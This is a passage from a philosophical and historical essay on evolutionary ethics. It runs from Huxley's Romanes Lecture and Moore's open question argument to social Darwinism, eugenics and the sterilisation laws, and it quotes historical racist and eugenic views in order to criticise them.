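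A reliable test would weaken Huxley's doubts about the gardener's skill in judging children, but his point about sympathy would still hold. That point resembles Darwin's reason for continuing to help the weak, though Huxley put it in terms of what a society needs in order to last.

Huxley's garden analogy gives everyone inside the wall food and protection but has no rule for deciding who counts as a weed, a weakness he passed over. His model colony is English and set in Tasmania as it was in the mid-eighteenth century. The settlers replace the native plants and animals with their own, and the administrator protects them by "extirpating" their rivals, including men. Huxley describes this coolly, as a condition of success. In the real Tasmania, violence and disease killed most of the Aboriginal people within a few decades of British settlement in 1803. Huxley did see that kindness has to have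 limits. He remarked that a gardener who treated slugs and trespassers as he would like to be treated in their place would soon have no garden, which may be a good reason for building a wall but doesn't help decide where to put it.

### Whether ethics can oppose its own origin

Spencer replied in a letter to the *Athenaeum*, a literary weekly, asking what the ethical man could be a product of, if not of the cosmic process. Seth, in *Man's Place in the Cosmos* (1893), reports that Huxley's critics all pointed to a note in which he had conceded that, strictly speaking, social life and ethics belong to the general process of evolution. Huxley saw no contradiction. He wrote in the Prolegomena that when a man pulls on both ends of a string to break it, one arm works against the other although both draw on the same strength. Two things with a common origin can still oppose each other, so Spencer's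 objection works only against the view that morality came from outside nature, which Huxley did not hold.

The critic and former clergyman Leslie Stephen had a better objection, that Huxley had misdescribed the struggle. In *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* (1893), Stephen observed that wolves depend on the sheep they eat and would starve if they ate them all. Species have "tacit alliances" as well as conflicts. Within a species, a bird takes risks for her young by sitting on her eggs, and if no bird did so the species would not outlast a generation. Human beings extended such alliances from the family to the clan and then to the nation. A Londoner doesn't scalp the first man he meets, because both gain from peace. Stephen allowed that something new begins when people want others to be happy for those others' sake, but he called even this a development of the old process.

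This is better history than Huxley's lecture, which went too far in saying that good conduct is "in all respects" opposed to what succeeds in the struggle for existence. Seth agreed with Stephen that temperance and energy help people to survive, though he doubted that non-human nature does much to encourage justice or truthfulness. Huxley himself wrote in the Prolegomena that tribes with more order and loyalty would outlast the others. If he had meant that morality consists in doing the opposite of whatever wins, he would still have been taking his standard from evolution and reversing it.

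Stephen then made claims that the history doesn't support. He asked how any quality that weakens a race could properly be called moral, and said he would reject any rule of conduct that tended to weaken one. By this rule, charity that multiplies beggars is immoral. This makes vigour the test of goodness, although near the end of the same essay he says that moral terms can't properly be applied to the struggle. The test also affected his judgement of history. He called the settlers' methods of destroying Native Americans detestable, but asked whether it was better for a country to hold a million of them or twenty million "civilised whites", and argued that the more civilised race would have displaced them anyway. This prediction makes the displacement sound blameless, as claims of inevitability usually do, but it doesn't show that the settlers had a right to the land.

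Huxley wrote to Stephen in October 1894 that he saw no real difference between them. Stephen, he said, was charitable enough to forgive the cosmos its general immorality because it had produced morality in one small corner. The friendly letter understates their disagreement. Even if Stephen was right about every alliance from the nest to the nation, the loyalty of a robber band would have the same evolutionary origin as the loyalty of a lifeboat crew, so that origin can't justify one over the other. Huxley's opposition between ethics and evolution needs a good deal of qualifying, but his point about justification doesn't depend on it.

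Seth pressed that point by asking what would follow if survival were the only standard. Whatever survived would be best because it had survived, and if changed conditions caused people to lose every virtue, nobody could call the change a loss. Spencer avoided this conclusion because he ranked animals by their amount of life rather than by survival.

Contemporaries reasonably asked Huxley for his own moral standard. The Spectator's *Professor Huxley on Ethics and Cosmic Forces* (1893) agreed that people shouldn't copy nature but found his ethical assumptions unclear. The Oxford Magazine called him an intuitionist, someone who holds that people know right from wrong directly. His letters suggest a mixed view. In November 1892 he defined moral duty as keeping the rules that contribute to the welfare of society, and added that some people have an innate sense of moral beauty. He never developed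 this into a theory, and fifty years later his grandson Julian Huxley tried to draw a standard from evolution. But the point about the thief doesn't depend on a theory, because one can see that nature provides no moral standard without knowing what does.

### Fitness for social life

The American philosopher John Dewey attacked Huxley's contrast between the gardener and nature. Dewey (1898), in *Evolution and Ethics*, accepted that a gardener struggles without end, but thought Huxley had misread the struggle, because the gardener uses one part of nature to control another. The sunlight and water he brings to his plot are as natural as the gorse he removes. Dewey thought people made the same mistake about "fit" when they judged human beings by conditions that had long since disappeared. A tiger's habits suit a jungle, but people live among laws, customs and other people's expectations. Dewey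 argued that human fitness has to mean fitness for those conditions, so "the unfit is practically the anti-social".

Dewey tested this on the hardest case, the care of the helpless. He imagined an early tribe considering whether to kill its old and sick members to improve its chances in war. Their leader advises against it, because in looking after them the tribe will learn foresight and build a loyalty that no rival can break. Dewey thought nobody could fault the leader's logic. It is a good answer to those who, like Spencer in 1851, assumed that hardship for the weak must make a people stronger. Yet the leader argues only that care will help the tribe win. If nursing the old had made the tribe lose its next war, he would have had no argument for it, unless he thought the old worth saving for their own sake.

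Dewey concluded that the fittest, measured by the whole of the existing conditions, is the best, and that we have no other standard. In a port that lives by the slave trade, a dealer who pays his debts and supports the local church fits the prevailing habits and ideals perfectly, while an abolitionist is a nuisance. By Dewey's measure the dealer looks like the better man. Dewey held, however, that fitness includes fitness for coming changes, and that a man adapted only to the present will go under. This helps the abolitionist if slavery is about to end, but if it will last another century, it is hard to show by Dewey's standard that he was right. Several futures are also usually possible, and people need a way to decide which of them to work for.

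Dewey's account of selection has a similar gap. Schools and public opinion encourage some acts and discourage others within a single lifetime, and Dewey saw no difference in principle between this and natural selection. But teachers, like Huxley's gardener, have purposes. A school can train children to inform on their neighbours as effectively as to share, so its success does not show that the lesson was worth teaching.

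### Kropotkin and mutual aid

Peter Kropotkin, a Russian geographer and anarchist who lived in England, thought Huxley had the biology wrong. He began his reply before the Romanes Lecture, answering an 1888 essay in which Huxley had likened the animal world to a gladiators' show. His articles ran through the 1890s, and he collected them in 1902 as *Mutual Aid*. As a young man he had looked in eastern Siberia and northern Manchuria for the bitter competition within species that he expected from reading Darwin, and had mostly failed to find it. He saw that snowstorms and floods killed great numbers of animals, and that where animals were plentiful they helped one another. Thousands of deer, for example, gathered from a vast territory to cross the Amur river ahead of the snow. He also described ants that feed hungry nestmates from their own crops, and pelicans that fish in a half-circle, driving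 prey towards the shore. He then turned to village communities, medieval guilds and lifeboat crews.

Darwin had used "struggle for existence" broadly enough to include a plant struggling against drought at the edge of a desert, and Kropotkin made a real correction by showing how often animals meet that kind of struggle together. He was weaker on how mutual aid spreads. He tended to say that it benefits the species, which doesn't explain why a member that takes help and gives none shouldn't do better still. Sidgwick had already drawn attention to Darwin's own worry on this point, that the bravest men, who risk their lives for others, would on average die in larger numbers and leave fewer children.

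Kropotkin also drew a moral from nature. He argued that animals do best when they avoid competition, so people should combine and help one another: "That is what Nature teaches us". This inference has the same form as the one he was attacking, with cooperation in place of combat. It still needs the bridge premise, and it depends on the facts about nature, some of which already counted against him. In the *Origin of Species* Darwin had described ants that raid other nests together and carry off the young to work as slaves. Those ants practise mutual aid about as well as any animal does, but they use it to do harm, as a well-run gang does.

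Kropotkin did not need the premise that what succeeds is good. He valued solidarity for reasons unrelated to animal behavior, and his evidence is useful against the claim that cooperation is hopeless because life is a fight. If animals and villages have cooperated for thousands of years, a reformer who proposes cooperation is at least proposing something possible.

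## G. E. Moore and the naturalistic fallacy, 1903 onward

Sidgwick and Huxley attacked the arguments for an evolutionary standard without spending much time on the word "good". G. E. Moore, a younger Cambridge philosopher, started with that word in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He complained that writers on ethics confused the question of which things are good with the question of what "good" means. Someone who says that friendship and music are good has named some good things but hasn't explained what he is claiming about them. Moore thought that no definition could explain it.

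Moore compared goodness to the colour yellow. A description can teach someone what a horse is, because a horse has parts, such as a heart, a liver and four legs, in a certain arrangement. Yellow has no parts to describe, so a person who has never seen it can't learn what it is from an account of light waves, even though all yellow things affect light in a certain way. Moore thought that all good things might likewise share some further property, but that "good" would still not mean that property.

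### The open question argument

Moore argues for this in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his book, using what later philosophers named the open question argument. Let N be any natural property, meaning one that the natural sciences or psychology study.

1. If "good" means N, then anyone who understands the words can see that N things are good.
2. But someone who understands the words can still sensibly ask whether an N thing is good.
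3. So "good" does not mean N.

Moore's main examples of proposed definitions of "good" were pleasure and "that which we desire to desire". He said that a person who asks whether pleasure is good is not merely wondering whether pleasure is pleasant. By contrast, nobody who knows the words wonders whether bachelors are unmarried, because "bachelor" means "unmarried man".

The same test works on "fitter". Suppose long-legged wolves on a certain plain raise three pups for every two that short-legged wolves raise. The long-legged wolves are then the fitter type there. A shepherd and a naturalist can both accept the figures and still disagree about whether the spread of long legs is good. If "better" meant "fitter", they could only be disagreeing about the number of pups, and a recount would settle it.

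"More evolved" needs a separate test because Spencer measured it by the length and breadth of life and by how far conduct helps the lives of others. Someone who knows how long and full a life was, and how much it added to other people's lives, can still sensibly ask whether it was a good one. Spencer himself raised a similar question when he asked whether life is worth living.

Moore tried only a few natural properties and invited readers to try others, so step 2 is a generalisation from examples, and an untested definition might still pass. That weakness matters less for the argument from winning, which depends only on the two definitions just tested.

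In *Desiring to Desire*, Pigden distinguishes this argument from an older one that Moore took from Sidgwick, which Pigden calls the Barren Tautology Argument. Bertrand Russell summarised the older argument in 1904, using evolutionary ethics as his example. Asked why someone should prefer this to that, the evolutionist replies that this is more evolved and that the more evolved is better. If "better" just means "more evolved", the evolutionist has said only that the more evolved is more evolved, which is no reason to prefer it.

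This older argument is narrower, but it is a stronger objection to using evolution as a guide to policy. Suppose a minister proposes to let weak firms fail because the firms that survive are the better ones. When someone asks how he knows, he says that surviving is what he means by "better". No evidence can now count against his claim, but it no longer gives a reason for the policy. Prior, in *The Naturalistic Fallacy*, concluded that Moore had not disproved naturalism in ethics but had exposed an inconsistency in some naturalists, and the minister is a fair example. The argument doesn't work against someone who offers a definition only to explain what people are doing when they call things good, and who doesn't use the definition to justify anything.

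### What Moore meant by a fallacy

Moore called the mistake of defining "good" as some other property the naturalistic fallacy. Sinclair (2019), in *The Naturalistic Fallacy and the History of Metaethics*, finds at least three different views that Moore treats as the fallacy in his book: that good has a definition at all, that it is identical with any property other than itself, and that it is identical with some natural or metaphysical property. On all three, a writer who defined "good" as "willed by God" would commit the fallacy, although God is not part of nature. Moore later called his treatment of the subject "a mass of confusions", though he still thought it had a true and important core. He also admitted that he had stretched the word "fallacy" by applying it to a false belief as well as to bad reasoning.

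Other writers have extended the term "naturalistic fallacy" further. According to PhilPapers' *The naturalistic fallacy*, people have used it for defining moral concepts in other terms, for identifying moral properties with other properties, and for deriving an "ought" from an "is". Hume's Law forbids the last of these. Moore's argument is a separate one, against people who try to get around Hume's Law by identifying moral properties with other properties.

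The argument also applied to Moore's own definition of what one ought to do as whatever will produce the most good. Russell pointed out that, on this definition, "one ought to do what will produce the most good" means only that what will produce the most good will produce the most good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), Moore soon gave up the definition.

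### Moore's case against Spencer

Moore discussed evolutionary ethics in sections 29 to 34 of his second chapter, *Naturalistic Ethics*. He chose Spencer because Spencer was the best-known proponent of evolutionary ethics, but admitted that the French philosopher Jean-Marie Guyau was a clearer example of the fallacy.

Moore began by clearing Darwin of blame. The theory of natural selection, he said, can't be used to judge whether the effects it explains are good or bad. Like Huxley, he noted that a cooling earth might favour some species that people consider far lower than themselves. He thought people had read progress into the theory because human beings had survived, and because Europeans seemed to be outlasting the native peoples of America, whom they ranked below themselves. "We can kill them more easily than they can kill us," he added, apparently with sarcasm.

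Moore then turned to a passage near the end of the second chapter of *The Data of Ethics*, where Spencer says that conduct "gains ethical sanction" as it becomes less warlike and more cooperative. Spencer calls this an implication of the theory of evolution, but his first two chapters had argued only that such conduct is more evolved. Moore said that, taken strictly, the passage equates being more evolved with being ethically better.

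Moore called Spencer's language "extremely loose" and said that nobody could attribute to Spencer the definite view that "better" means "more evolved", or even that the more evolved is therefore better. He claimed only that these ideas had influenced Spencer, because he found it hard to explain otherwise why Spencer offered no proof that the more evolved is better.

In the third chapter of Spencer's book, Moore found a different view, that life is good only if it brings more agreeable feeling than disagreeable. On this view, he wrote, "No conduct is better, because it is more evolved." The degree of evolution "can at most be a criterion" of value, and only if someone proves that the more evolved is always, on the whole, the pleasanter. This is a form of the indicator claim, and Moore thought it was probably Spencer's main view.

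Moore also had an objection to Spencer's view that doesn't depend on the meaning of any word. Spencer thought more evolved conduct was better if it produced more life and life contained more pleasure than pain. If one way of living produces 100 units of life with a surplus of 1 unit of pleasure in each, and another produces 40 units of life with a surplus of 5 in each, the total surpluses are 100 and 200. The first meets both of Spencer's conditions, but someone who values only pleasure should choose the second. To get his conclusion, Spencer has to show that total pleasure rises with the amount of life, or else value life for its own sake. Moore thought Spencer had left it unclear which he meant.

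Moore also suspected Spencer of using "good" to mean "pleasant", since Spencer had written that virtue cannot be defined except in terms of happiness. This would also be the naturalistic fallacy, with pleasure in place of evolution. Moore was cautious about this charge too, because he thought Spencer's words usually expressed several inconsistent views at once.

Modern defenders of Spencer hold that critics have attributed to him a view he rejected. The essay *Will the Real Herbert Spencer Please Stand Up?* relies on his value-free use of "fit". This answers people who say that Spencer equated the fit with the good, but Moore was objecting to "more evolved", which Spencer did use to rank animals, people and conduct as higher or lower.

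A stronger defence of Spencer is that he was a utilitarian. He accepted happiness as the ultimate end in a letter to Mill, and thought the letter important enough to reprint in two later books, according to David Weinstein's *Notes to Herbert Spencer* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Mill replied in a footnote to *Utilitarianism* that he disagreed with nothing in Spencer's doctrine except the word "necessarily". If a leading utilitarian found so little to dispute, it is hard to believe that evolution was Spencer's real standard. Weinstein also notes that the philosopher Hastings Rashdall, like Moore, accused Spencer of confusing an explanation of morality with a justification of it.

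The defence succeeds against the popular version of Moore's charge, in which Spencer simply defined "good" as "more evolved". It is less effective against Moore himself, who quoted Spencer's chapter on happiness at length and said that it contradicted the identity claim. Moore was less fair in taking the missing step as a sign of confusion. Spencer did claim too much at the end of chapter two, but he supplied the step, his premise about pleasure, in chapter three, and stating a conclusion early doesn't show that he mistook one property for another.

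### What Moore allowed

Moore reserved the name "Evolutionistic Ethics" for the view that people should follow the course evolution is taking simply because evolution is taking it. He listed three other views that involve no fallacy: that evolution has in fact been progress, that being more evolved is a sign of being better, and that studying evolution helps people find out what they can achieve and by what means.

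Moore thought that none of these gave evolution much importance in ethics. People need a standard of value before they can judge that evolution has been progress, and they have to apply it to each change separately, because a change for the better on the whole may include changes for the worse. They also can't show that being more evolved is a sign of goodness until they know what is good, and Moore thought that they would then hardly need the sign.

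Moore dismissed the indicator claim too quickly. A farmer may know that she wants wheat with a heavy crop and resistance to rust, and still not know which of twenty varieties has both. If one of them has lasted for a century on the farms around her, that is useful evidence, even though its survival is not what makes it good. Knowing the standard doesn't tell people which things meet it, so an easily observed sign can be useful. Moore was right that somebody has to check the sign against the standard, but his argument doesn't show that the sign must fail. Similarly, defenders of the process claim, which holds that open competition gives better results than steering, can use any standard of better results that they can justify.

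Moore had a good reply to those who side with evolution because they think it is bound to win. He said that evolution, in Spencer's sense, is a stretch of history that happened because conditions on earth were of a certain kind, not a law like gravity. Under other conditions, the same laws of natural selection would lead from higher forms to lower ones, or to the extinction of mankind. He thought people respect evolution because they take it for a law of nature, and respect laws of nature because they imagine that this desirable process is one of them.

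### Frankena and the charge of begging the question

The American philosopher William Frankena published the best-known reply to Moore, *The naturalistic fallacy* (1939). Someone who defines "good" as "pleasant" thinks the two words name a single property. Moore says this person has confused two properties, but whether there are two is what they disagree about. Moore therefore can't use the charge of fallacy to refute the definition, because he has to refute it before he can make the charge.

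Frankena's objection is clearly right about the name. Whether it also defeats the open question argument depends on what makes a question open. As Sinclair explains, if a question is open when the meanings of its words don't settle it, someone who defines "good" as "pleasant" will deny that "Is pleasure good?" is open. But if a question is open when a speaker can't settle it at once by thinking about the words, step 1 of the argument fails, because some truths about meaning are not obvious. A child who uses the word "circle" correctly may still wonder whether every point on a circle is equally far from the centre. Philosophers call this problem the paradox of analysis. If a correct definition had to be obvious to everyone who uses the word, no definition could teach anyone anything, and Moore spent much of his career looking for informative definitions.

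Moore's defenders reply that reflection removes this kind of doubt. Once the child sees how a pair of compasses works, she can't go on wondering. The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross observed in 1930, however, that even somebody who becomes convinced that only pleasure is good doesn't come to see "pleasure is good" as merely explaining the word "good". Pigden therefore proposes a weaker argument. If some competent speakers can clearly conceive of an N thing that isn't good, that is evidence, though not proof, that "good" doesn't mean N. The argument has to be made separately for each proposed definition, and it loses some force when the definition is complicated and its consequences are hard to think through.

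"Fitter" is a fairly simple candidate for the meaning of "good." Biologists have argued for decades over its exact definition, but none of their disputes is about whether a trait must be good to count as fit. Knowing everything about the malaria parasite's reproductive success does not seem to make it harder for a biologist to regret that success. The argument against "good" meaning "fit" is therefore about as strong as such an argument can be.

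### One property with two names

In the 1970s and 1980s, philosophers found a different weakness in Moore's reasoning. Moore assumed that the meaning of a word such as "good" is the property it names, so that two words with different meanings must name two properties. But "water" and "H2O" differ in meaning and name the same substance. Spencer mentioned in 1872 that people took water for an element for more than two thousand years before chemists proved it was a compound. Throughout that time, anyone who understood the words could sensibly have asked whether water was a compound, even though it was one.

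The New Zealand philosopher Bob Durrant applied this point to Moore in 1970. Later naturalists, including Richard Boyd, David Brink and Nicholas Sturgeon, built theories on the same point, holding that goodness may be a natural property even though no natural term means the same as "good". On this view the open question argument shows only that there are two concepts, not that there are two properties.

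Derek Parfit later replied that the comparison with water fails. To be water is to be whatever explains the behaviour of the stuff in lakes and rivers, which leaves a gap that chemists filled with H2O. He thought that "good" has no such gap, since to be good is not to be whatever does a certain job. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons added a thought experiment. Imagine two planets where people use the word "good" in the same way, to praise and to guide their choices. On one planet, people's use of the word depends on what keeps groups together, and on the other, on what makes individuals happy. If a person from each planet argued about whether to sacrifice an unhappy minority, they would seem to disagree. But if "good" worked as "water" does, they would not be disagreeing, because each would be talking about a different property.

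According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have not reached a consensus on Moore's argument. *The Semantic Naturalist Fallacy* describes a narrower agreement that Moore did not refute every kind of naturalism, though many philosophers think his open question argument works against the kind that relies on definitions. Someone who wants to say that goodness is fitness can therefore present this as a discovery, like the discovery that water is H2O, rather than as a definition.

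But a discovered identity has to fit the cases. Nobody would have accepted that water is H2O if half the lakes in Europe had turned out to contain something else. If goodness is the same property as fitness, then everything fit is good to the extent that it is fit, and becoming fitter always means becoming better. That claim can be checked against examples without any theory of meaning.

### The parasite

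People catch Guinea worm by drinking water that contains its larvae. The female grows under the skin and emerges about a year later through a burning blister, usually on the leg. Many sufferers cool the leg in a pond, where the worm releases new larvae into water that other people drink. Suppose that one strain burns more than another, so more of its victims wade into the pond, and it leaves three descendants for every two left by the milder strain. The more painful strain is fitter, so according to the identity claim it is better.

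Most people would take this as a refutation, and it requires no view about whether goodness is a natural property. The case is not unusual. Spencer, who thought that most animal species were parasites, wrote of the "countless elaborate appliances" that let them torture their hosts. He ranked most parasites low, so the parasite is not a counterexample to the claim that what is "more evolved" in his sense is better. The counterexample to that claim is a long, busy life with more misery than pleasure.

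The worm is good of its kind, as a sharp knife is a good knife, but this does not show that the world is better for having it. A poison that kills quickly is also a good poison. A defender might count only lasting success, but Guinea worm has infected people since ancient times. Or he might count only success that does no harm to others. This gives the right answer about the worm, but it uses harm as a standard, so goodness no longer consists of fitness alone.

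He can also accept the case and say that the more painful strain really is better. This is consistent, and philosophers sometimes keep a theory despite its shocking implications. Hedonists, for instance, accept that a sadist's pleasure is good in itself. But hedonists can reply that pleasure seems worth having to the person who feels it. It is hard to think of a similar defense of leaving more descendants than a rival, unless those descendants have lives worth living, and then the goodness comes from the lives.

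Accepting the case creates other problems. The villager with the worm in her leg wants it out, and her neighbours want clean water. If "good" now means "fit", they will need another word for what they want. They will then ask the old questions about what to do using that word, and the defender's theory won't answer them. His theory also makes a thing's goodness depend on its environment. When villagers learned to filter their drinking water, the worm became less fit, so on his view it became worse, although the worm itself had not changed. If the filters wore out and nobody replaced them, it would become better again. Whichever side won, he would have to say that the better side had won, so he could not advise anyone beforehand which side to help.

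## Social Darwinism in politics, 1880–1945, and the historians' dispute

By 1903, when Moore published *Principia Ethica*, people in business and politics had been inferring merit from success for more than twenty years. Some had in mind competition between individuals earning a living, others between nations at war, and others between family lines that passed on good or bad heredity. The policies they supported depended largely on which kind of competition they meant. Historians later called nearly all of these people social Darwinists, and have argued ever since about whether the name fits.

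### Sumner and Carnegie on wealth

For William Graham Sumner, who taught political and social science at Yale from 1872, the competitors were individuals. He favored laissez-faire, which keeps the government out of trade and contracts. He put it mildly in a passage that Liberty Fund (2017) reprints: "Do not meddle; wait and observe. Do not regulate; study." He applied the rule to the rich as well as the poor. Leonard (2009), in *Origins of the myth of social Darwinism*, notes that Sumner opposed the tariff that shielded American manufacturers from foreign competition, and that in 1909 he accused the Republican Party of using its power for "plutocratic ends".

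Most of Sumner's case against reform had nothing to do with biology. In *What Social Classes Owe to Each Other* (1883), he described A and B passing a law to make C help D. C is the "forgotten man", who works, pays and has no say. This objection to poor relief is about fairness to C, and its merits do not depend on whether species evolved.

Sumner did sometimes appeal to evolution. FEE defends him by quoting his remark that rattlesnakes may survive where horses die, which shows that he knew the fittest need not be the most virtuous. But in *The Challenge of Facts* he wrote that people can choose only between "liberty, inequality, survival of the fittest" and their opposites, and that the first choice "carries society forward and favors all its best members". The rattlesnake remark does not support that claim. Sumner needed evidence that the people who succeed in a free market also do the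 most good there.

Sumner defended this by arguing that millionaires were a product of natural selection, which picked out the few people able to run very large businesses, and that society got a good bargain from them. This is a form of the indicator claim, so it holds only where the rules reward that ability, and Sumner believed that the tariff rewarded political friends instead. Someone could not tell from the size of a fortune whether it was deserved, and would have to look into how its owner had made it.

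The steelmaker Andrew Carnegie, an admirer of Spencer, used the argument more openly. In *Wealth* (1889), he admitted that factory production had serious drawbacks. Employers and workers no longer knew one another, and competition forced an employer of thousands into strict economies, above all on wages. He defended the law of competition with both the inevitability claim ("It is here; we cannot evade it") and the process claim, that mankind as a whole gained from competition, however hard it was on particular people, because it "insures the survival of the fittest in every department".

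Carnegie's best evidence was for the process claim. He said goods had become so cheap that a labourer now had more comforts than a farmer had a few generations earlier. This is a good reason to prefer factories to cottage workshops, and it judges competition by how people live, without assuming that the winners deserve to win. It doesn't show that wages had to be as low as they were, or that a few people had to control industry. Three years later, his company cut pay rates at its Homestead works and broke the union there after a gun battle that killed at least ten people.

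Carnegie also said that a talent for organisation must be rare because it always brings its owner enormous rewards. This makes income the proof of talent, so no rich man can lack it. Carnegie didn't really believe this, because he thought rich men's sons usually turned out badly and that leaving them a fortune was like leaving them a curse. He wanted the state to take at least half of a millionaire's estate at death, at a time when Pennsylvania took a tenth. He thought it better still for a rich man to live modestly and give away the surplus in his lifetime as "agent and trustee for his poorer brethren".

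So Carnegie welcomed the survival of the fittest but also favoured very heavy inheritance taxes. The weak point in his plan is the idea that a rich man should act as "trustee" for the poor. Carnegie thought a city gained more from a free library than from the same money paid out in wages, some of which would go on drink and overeating. He was treating success in business as evidence of wisdom about what other people need. Yet he also wrote that spending a fortune well takes as much ability as making one, and learning to make cheap steel does not teach a man whether steelworkers on twelve-hour shifts would rather have a library or a shorter day.

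Few American businessmen argued as Carnegie did. Leonard, drawing on earlier historians, reports that businessmen usually defended their wealth by appealing to religion, the common good or stories of poor boys who had worked their way up.

### Pearson, Bernhardi and Kellogg on war

Karl Pearson, a socialist and one of the founders of modern statistics, thought that competition between fellow citizens wasted a country's strength. He cared about competition between nations. He lectured on the subject in Newcastle in November 1900, while Britain was fighting the Boers in South Africa, and published the lecture as *National Life from the Standpoint of Science*. He said history showed only one way to a high civilisation, "the struggle of race with race". He concluded that a nation should narrow the gap between its classes and see that most of its children came from what he called the better stocks.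 Abroad, it should fight peoples he considered inferior and compete with its equals for trade routes and raw materials. He described the peoples who had perished in this struggle as "stepping stones" for mankind.

Pearson's argument works only if wars favour the qualities that make a civilisation high, but they favour many other things. Smallpox did much to defeat the Aztecs, and the Spaniards' resistance to it was not a mark of higher civilisation. Conquest also seldom replaces one population with another. The Normans conquered England in 1066, but most children born there afterwards were still English, so any inherited qualities that helped the Normans win hardly spread. The people who suffered in these conquests, like the widows and orphans in Spencer's argument against poor relief, were not the people who gained.

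The retired Prussian general Friedrich von Bernhardi went further in *Germany and the Next War* (1911). He called war a "biological necessity", without which feeble nations would hold back growing ones. He urged Germany to prepare for war and not to let treaties or arbitration stand in its way. He held that might was the supreme right and that war gave "a biologically just decision".

Bernhardi's rule comes very close to the identity claim and shares its weakness of giving no advice beforehand. A German in 1911 could not have used it to decide whether Germany ought to fight, and anyone who still held it in 1918 had to call Germany's defeat just. Without some further reason to respect only victories by force, the rule doesn't even favour war over arbitration, since a state that gains a province from a tribunal has won it too.

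Allied propagandists made Bernhardi's book famous, but its influence in Germany is hard to judge. Vernon Kellogg, a Stanford biologist, gave a firsthand account of some German officers' beliefs in *Headquarters Nights* (1917). He had lived for months among officers at the German army's headquarters while organising food relief in occupied Belgium and France, and the book describes their conversation at dinner. The ablest of them was a biologist whom he called Professor von Flussen. Von Flussen held that human groups must fight, as other living things do, to test each form of society, and that the best should then impose its ways on the rest or destroy them.

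Kellogg noticed that the officers also assumed that the Germans were the chosen people and had the best form of society. But people who already know which society is best don't need a war to find out, and their standard for judging it must have come from somewhere else. Kellogg's book is better evidence of what some officers said than of why Germany fought. He had been a pacifist until these conversations changed his mind, and he published them after the United States had entered the war.

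Others who worried about heredity concluded that war was a disaster. According to Leonard, the biologist David Starr Jordan, Stanford's president, protested against the First World War because it killed the fittest men while the weaklings stayed at home. Jordan and Pearson agreed that a nation should breed from its best stock, but Pearson was thinking about which nation would win, while Jordan was thinking about which men in each nation would survive to have children.

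### Eugenics and the sterilisation laws

Francis Galton, Darwin's cousin, coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the improvement of human heredity by selective breeding. In 1904 he wrote, "What Nature does blindly, slowly, and ruthlessly, man may do providently, quickly, and kindly." In *Hereditary Genius* (1869) he had traced nearly 1,000 eminent men in about 300 families and found that a man was more likely to be eminent the more closely he was related to one of them. Galton concluded that ability is inherited. Some of it surely is, but a judge's son in Victorian England also had his father's money, schooling and friends, and Galton had no good way to separate their effects from those of heredity. He treated family lines as the competitors, and his policy was mainly to encourage able people to marry early and have many children.

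Many of those who took up the idea were reformers who wanted the state to do more. Leonard's *Mistaking Eugenics for Social Darwinism* traces it through the American economists who campaigned for labour laws. In 1910 Royal Meeker, later the federal Commissioner of Labor, favoured a minimum wage even if it put the least productive workers out of work, because the state could then support them and prevent "the multiplication of the breed". Henry Seager of Columbia University wanted to cut off "undesirable" lines of heredity by isolation or sterilisation. The English socialist Sidney Webb saw that such a programme left no room for laissez-faire, and wrote that a consistent eugenicist "must interfere, interfere, interfere!"

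In 1924 Virginia passed a law that let its institutions sterilise inmates with supposedly hereditary insanity or "feeble-mindedness". The superintendent of one institution chose Carrie Buck for the test case. Her foster parents had put her there at 17 because she was pregnant, and she later said that their nephew had raped her. Her mother was already an inmate. The evidence against her baby was a social worker's opinion that the child, at a few months old, looked not quite normal.

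The Supreme Court upheld Virginia's sterilisation law in *Buck v. Bell* (1927) by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote the opinion, argued that if the state can ask its best citizens to die in war, it can ask lesser sacrifices of people who are already a burden on it. He added that the principle that allows compulsory vaccination is broad enough to allow sterilisation, and concluded, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." The comparison with vaccination is poor because a vaccine also protects the person who gets it. Carrie Buck's daughter, the third generation, later made the honour roll at her school, which undermines Holmes's factual claim.

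Twenty-two years earlier, Holmes had dissented in *Lochner v. New York* (1905). The Court struck down a New York law that limited bakery workers to ten hours a day and sixty a week, because it interfered with freedom of contract. Holmes wrote that the Fourteenth Amendment "does not enact Mr. Herbert Spencer's Social Statics", the 1851 book in which Spencer had opposed poor relief. Readers have often taken this as a rejection of social Darwinism.

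The two opinions are legally consistent, because Holmes thought judges should usually let elected legislatures have their way. But deference does not explain everything he wrote. He refused to read Spencer into the Constitution, yet he still believed in selection. Leonard quotes a letter to the political scientist Harold Laski in which Holmes said that in upholding the sterilisation law he felt he was "getting near to the first principle of real reform". In 1873, commenting on a strike by London gas workers, he had already criticised Spencer for expecting the law to stand above the struggle between interests. Holmes thought that legislation reflects whichever interest is strongest and so helps the fittest to survive, like every other device of man or beast. On that view, if the bakers were strong enough to get a law passed, the law was their victory in the struggle, and judges who struck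 it down were interfering with that struggle.

The German government passed its own sterilisation law in July 1933, less than six months after Hitler took power. Special courts, each made up of a judge and two doctors, could order the operation for people with conditions such as schizophrenia, epilepsy, hereditary blindness, "feeble-mindedness" or severe alcoholism. Doctors sterilised about 400,000 people under the law by 1945. In the United States, the total under state laws was more than 60,000 over some seventy years. Scandinavian democracies had similar programmes. Leonard puts the Swedish total at more than 60,000 between 1941 and 1975, over 90% of them women, though not all were sterilised against their will. From 1939, German officials and doctors also murdered at least 200,000 disabled people.

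### Who was the fittest?

Eugenicists often spoke as though Darwin had given them their standard, but their main complaint, that the wrong people were having the most children, contradicted him. Theodore Roosevelt called this "the elimination instead of the survival of the fittest". In 1907 Webb repeated Pearson's warning that a quarter of British parents were producing half of the next generation, and feared that the country would end up "falling to the Irish and the Jews".

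Suppose 100 parents have 100 children between them. On Pearson's figures, the 25 prolific parents have 50 of the children, or 2 each, and the other 75 parents have the other 50, or two-thirds of a child each. If the difference is heritable, the prolific group has three times the fitness of the rest. Writers of the time called this trend "survival of the unfittest", which Leonard says is a contradiction in Darwin's terms. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane wrote in 1941, in a passage reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution quotes* (2012), that because the poor have more children than the rich, "they are fitter from a Darwinian point of view". He added that if social Darwinism means anything, it should mean recognising this.

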